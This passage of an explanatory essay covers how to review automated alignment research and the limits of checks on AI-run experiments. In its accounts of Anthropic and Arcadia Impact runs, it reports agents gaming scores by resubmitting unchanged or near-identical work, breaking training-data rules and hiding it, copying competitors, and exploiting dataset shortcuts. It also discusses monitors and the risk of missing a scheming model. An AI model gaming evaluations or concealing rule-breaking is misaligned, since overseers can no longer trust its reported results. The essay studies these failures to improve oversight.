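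The reviewer should therefore meet the same standard as the author. An objection needs to identify the sentence, the defect, and the file or test result that shows it. For example, a reviewer should write "The interval runs from −5 to 13 points, so the data don't show that variant A is more honest" rather than "The sample may be too small," so that the author can check the objection. One participant in the DiscoveryAgent study disputed an error that the audit agent had reported and pointed to a figure in the paper. The agent then withdrew the objection because the two numbers measured different things.

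### Lenient reviewers and polished text

Overall scores are a poor basis for trusting a report. The two models Alharbi tested gave papers average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, including papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected, with an average score of 3.4. The models found 12% of the planted errors, and 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims. Newer models are much better at finding errors, but their leniency still varies, as it did between the two judges in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study.

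A team can measure its own reviewer by mixing in findings it knows to be faulty or sound. This takes a fair number of findings, because if the reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted faults, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Someone should also check that the planted faults are real. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 40 of the errors it had planted in papers and found that only 33 were clearly valid. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured catch rate is probably too high.

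Another weakness of overall scores is that better writing can raise them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single automated rewrite of 60 conference papers raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. The rewrite added no experiments, and much of the new text consisted of interpretations that the results didn't support. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude reviewers did, possibly because models prefer text like their own.

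The author can resolve some objections by changing the text, for example by saying that variant A's four-point lead could be noise. Rewording isn't enough if the objection is that the agent chose benchmark 7 after seeing the results. In that case, the author has to disclose the other 39 comparisons or run a fresh test. The reviewer should compare the revised claims, numbers and code with the originals and decide whether each objection has been met.

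Resubmitting a finding until it passes is another form of post hoc selection. Suppose an agent keeps rewording a faulty finding and submitting it to a reviewer that misses the fault 30% of the time and judges each version independently. The finding has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of passing at least once in three attempts. Each new reviewer should therefore see the earlier versions and verdicts, and a claim that has failed should pass only if the author has narrowed it, corrected the analysis, or shown that the objection was wrong.

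## What this means for automated alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems safe and faithful to their developers' intentions, and AI agents do a growing share of it. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides this work into three types: running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned, for example by writing their training data. Most published tests of agents cover the experiments and the training.

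Agents make the same mistakes in alignment research as in other analyses, but a false finding can have far worse consequences. If an agent wrongly reports that a new product page increases sales, the company finds out when sales don't rise. Suppose the developer in the invented experiment releases variant C after reading in the summary that it is "significantly more honest". If variant C deceives people in situations that the ten benchmarks don't cover, the developer may not find out until it has done harm.

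### Agents against ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents invented training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

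Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.90 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of the percentages closed across benchmarks, which is lowered by uneven progress. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%.

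The researchers built in several of the checks that earlier sections recommend. Before training, each agent had to describe its method in writing, and it couldn't change the description after seeing the result. A monitor compared the description with the code. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The agents developed the method for deception on a model with 2 billion parameters, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

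The most convincing evidence comes from Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and tests another in conversation. The methods improved behaviour in almost every Petri comparison, and the researchers had not used Petri to choose them. The results from the larger models are slightly less independent because they came from the hidden benchmark, which the researchers had used to decide which of the leading methods to test further.

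### Three claims from the study

In a chart in Anthropic's announcement, automated researchers close 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers close 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, and agents tried more than 150 methods in a typical run. The 20% is the average for six people's proposals. According to the announcement, Claude's best method is 20% ahead of the top human proposal, a much smaller lead than the chart shows.

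The 28 researchers across seven failures had up to eight hours each and couldn't use scores to revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would typically score about 8 points too high. That is small compared with the 82% in the main deception run, but it could be a noticeable part of the 26% for sycophancy.

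Another claim was that the methods preserved the models' general abilities. The study rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of ability fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single drop was significant. But if training had no effect on this ability, ten falls out of ten would happen only about once in 1,000 times. (Some of the ten share a baseline model, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

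The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, is more careful. Its title drops "reliably", and its abstract describes the methods as "largely preserving" general ability rather than "preserving" it.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic's announcement calls the training set of 2,400 examples "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. But Sonnet was optimizing for this audit, which covers only the ten failures, while production training has to address many other behaviours. The result doesn't show that the small set could replace production training, and Chen and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly apply to overall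 alignment.

A monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts afterwards and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and the others broke the rules on training data or tried to hide that they had. The study reports no methods from these 39 attempts. The true number may be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may miss the same things they do. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning.

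### The earlier study of weak teachers

Anthropic had published a similar experiment in April. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (P − W) / (S − W)

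Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and P is its accuracy with the new method. If W is 60%, S is 80% and P is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000, on the task of judging which of two chat responses people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that one of the agents' two best methods scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened coding performance.

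The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report calls it one of the agents' top ideas and gives its PGR as 0.78. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the method with a PGR of 0.97 had failed in production, when it seems nobody tested it there. A reviewer can catch this kind of provenance error by tracing the claim to the original report.

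The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics and coding tasks, some exploited patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the weak teacher. These shortcuts also worked on the separate test questions, which contained the same patterns. Anthropic disqualified these entries and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

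### Judging a whole run

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact examined three of its own automated research runs in 2026 and found it hard to tell how well they had gone. In each, several Claude agents submitted work to a shared leaderboard, typically about 200 times in 16 hours. The team tried judging the runs by their scores, by asking the researchers and by analysing transcripts. It now relies most on "check-ins", in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what it is working on. Another model then rates how well the agent's goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

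In one run, agents taught a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and that another had decided the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit the noise.

In another run, agents had to train a model to have a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so they devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team considers this the most successful of the three runs, although the agents' descriptions of their work became so obscure that the work was hard to verify.

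The remaining run had no objective score. Agents collected evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have absorbed Claude's opinions, and a model graded each draft. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to get a higher grade by chance. They continued even when the researchers intervened. The researchers had prescribed the post's conclusion, which may have encouraged the resubmissions. The researcher dismissed a repeat of the run as a failure, but the check-ins showed periods of real data collection.

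In one run, a rising score hid wasted work. A researcher's impression was too favourable in one case and too harsh in another. Check-ins did better, but they depend partly on agents describing their own work truthfully, and three runs are too few to show how often check-ins miss something.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for model use per question. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups as they would submissions to a major conference.

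Both papers were rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on controlling a language model's personality, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". For the other paper, the agent looked for signals inside a model that would show when new data differ from the data the model was built for. It tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful ones exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

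One finding was close to vacuous. The agent trained a model on a harmless style of writing and reported that this didn't lead to harmful actions. The agent's own AI reviewer pointed out that the result was nearly true by definition.

The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They seldom redesigned an experiment, and neither agent started over with a new approach. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would also have been right about these two.

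Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and still produced misleading papers. But the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems when it attempted one of the questions, though newer models may do better.

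### Could honest research produce a false all-clear?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. The argument has five main premises.

The argument begins with the goal of the research, an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The developer needs the estimate to show a low risk and to be accurate. This premise is mostly a definition, and a narrow one, since a model can be dangerous without scheming. The experiments above measure behaviours that might be relevant to this probability, but none of them estimates it.

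The next premise is that the assessment depends on judgements that have no clear standard of correctness and that people often get wrong. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and must judge how informative those are. Anthropic's two studies support this premise. In the August study, training on several benchmarks also improved behaviour in the Petri audits, so benchmarks are somewhat informative. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last after further training on other tasks, and in the April study a method that worked well on small models had no detectable benefit in production.

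From this, Bowkis and colleagues infer that the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, because agents learn from human judgements that have the same flaws. The evidence is mixed. Experts easily recognized the problems in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, but those experts had spent months on the same questions. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, most reviewers saw no serious problem in analyses that agents had selected to fit a persona. Published studies can only report errors that somebody found, so the number of undetected errors is unknown.

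The fourth premise is that errors in AI research are harder to catch than errors in human research. Training rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

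The unexpected shortcuts in Anthropic's April study are evidence that agents make unfamiliar mistakes. But Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. None of these studies compares how often reviewers catch human and AI errors in similar alignment research, so the premise that AI errors are harder to catch is plausible but untested.

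Finally, other sciences can correct their mistakes through later work, but an error in a safety assessment may come to light only after the developer has released a dangerous model. Trials can reveal some errors without doing harm, as when Anthropic tried a method in production and found that it didn't help. But developers can't rely on such trials for behaviour that appears only when a model has a real opportunity to do harm, or only when it believes nobody is testing it.

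Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before developers depend on them. Agents might learn on tasks that people can check, then apply the skill to tasks that people can't. Or people might break a hard judgement into parts that are easier to check, with help from AI. Neither approach yet has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

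### Ten tests that share a flaw

Suppose a developer runs ten tests for a dangerous behaviour, and each misses it 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten miss the behaviour, that probability is at least 5%, about 500,000 times higher.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. In this table, each test still misses the behaviour 20% of the time overall:

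| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Adding a different kind of test helps more than adding another of the same kind, even if the different one is less accurate. If an eleventh test misses the behaviour 40% of the time but doesn't share the flaw in the first ten, the chance that all eleven miss it falls from 5% to 2% (0.05 × 0.4).

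Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the dangerous behaviour, and suppose a safe model always passes. After ten passes, the chance that the model has the behaviour is about one in 90 million if the tests are independent, but about one in 180 if they might share the flaw. The safety assessment can therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands even if every individual result is correct. The answer depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of a shared flaw, which is a matter of judgement.

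Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a model is not scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten findings may be wrong. Tests can also share a grading model, a dataset or a training process. If the grading model in the invented experiment scores confident answers as honest, a variant that has only learned to sound confident will improve on all ten benchmarks.

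There is already evidence that agents' work is correlated. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. Some of this was by design, since the agents could read each other's results. But when Arcadia Impact repeated its blog-post run with a different Claude model, both runs independently used the same unusual statistic as their main evidence. A reviewer who read both reports might have counted that statistic as two pieces of evidence.

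### Evaluating outputs and processes

Bowkis and colleagues mostly ask whether people can judge the research itself. In a 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that people can also judge the process that produced it. Someone who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it and how. For an AI system, evidence about the process includes its behavior on tasks people can check and what researchers learn by examining its internals. This evidence matters most where the output is hardest to judge, but it is weaker than the evidence we usually have about human colleagues, since we often have good reason to believe they are trying to do honest work.

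Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research, such as Anthropic's two studies, aims to improve a clear score. In normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as making an overall case that a model is safe, people may only be able to think and argue.

He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. The study by Kirgis and colleagues partly supports his view, since the experts could tell that the agents had done poor research. But that kind of evaluation is expensive, and few developers could find a reviewer who has already spent months on each question an agent studies.

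Carlsmith is also optimistic because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields, and because agents that are good at experiments could test ways of supervising the harder, conceptual work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) similarly argues that giving scored tasks to agents would leave people more time to decide what is worth measuring.

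*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) makes a more ambitious argument, suggesting that 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, could do more in months than the field has done so far. They might well find ideas that people have missed, but copies of the same researcher may share the same blind spots, and somebody still has to evaluate their work. Anthropic's summary of the April study suggests that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

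Optimists can also reply that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can correct a shared error once they notice it. Readers who know that AI-written research is unreliable will also give it less weight, so the main harm may be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is a good reply if readers do discount the work, but a company in a hurry to release a model has a strong incentive not to, and nobody has measured how decision-makers respond to such reports.

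### Which checks carry over

Nearly all the checks in the earlier sections apply to alignment experiments that produce a score. Reviewers can trace each number to its run, count the methods and training runs from which the winner was chosen, and retrain the winner with new random seeds. They can also give the agent two copies of the same model as a null comparison, or correct for the number of behaviours tested.

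Held-out tests also work if the agent can't use them during its search. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) let an agent check a model's safety on 338 questions any number of times, and tested the model on another 337 only after the agent had committed to a final version. A shortcut may work on both sets, so a reviewer should also want a different kind of test, such as Petri in the August study.

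Checks for side effects need more data than they usually get. An unpaired test needs about 1,400 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 65%. With 200 questions, a finding of "no significant loss" is nearly vacuous, and a reviewer should ask for the confidence interval instead.

When nobody knows whether a model is safe, researchers can create a partial ground truth by deliberately training models to have a known flaw and counting how many a test catches. If the test catches all of 30 such models, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it could be higher for flaws that arise on their own. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest practising on research questions whose answers are known but too recent for the agent to have learned, and having one agent hide errors in a set of papers for others to find.

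The statistical checks can't show whether a test measures the right thing. No sample size can show that an honesty benchmark captures the kind of dishonesty that matters, and neither can a test on shuffled data. Repeated runs may agree because they share an assumption. Another model's score for the argument is one more opinion, and that model may miss the same problems. These checks can't validate the overall safety assessment either, since it can't be compared with a known answer until after the decision.

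A reviewer can still make the assumptions visible. The write-up should list what each piece of evidence depends on, such as a grading model, a dataset or a theory. The reviewer can then set aside all the evidence that depends on one item and see what remains. In the invented experiment, all the evidence depends on the grading model, so nothing remains without it. Even if variant C had improved on all ten benchmarks, the report to the people deciding on its release should read: "Variant C scored higher on all ten honesty benchmarks. One model graded every answer, and we have not checked its grades against people's judgements."
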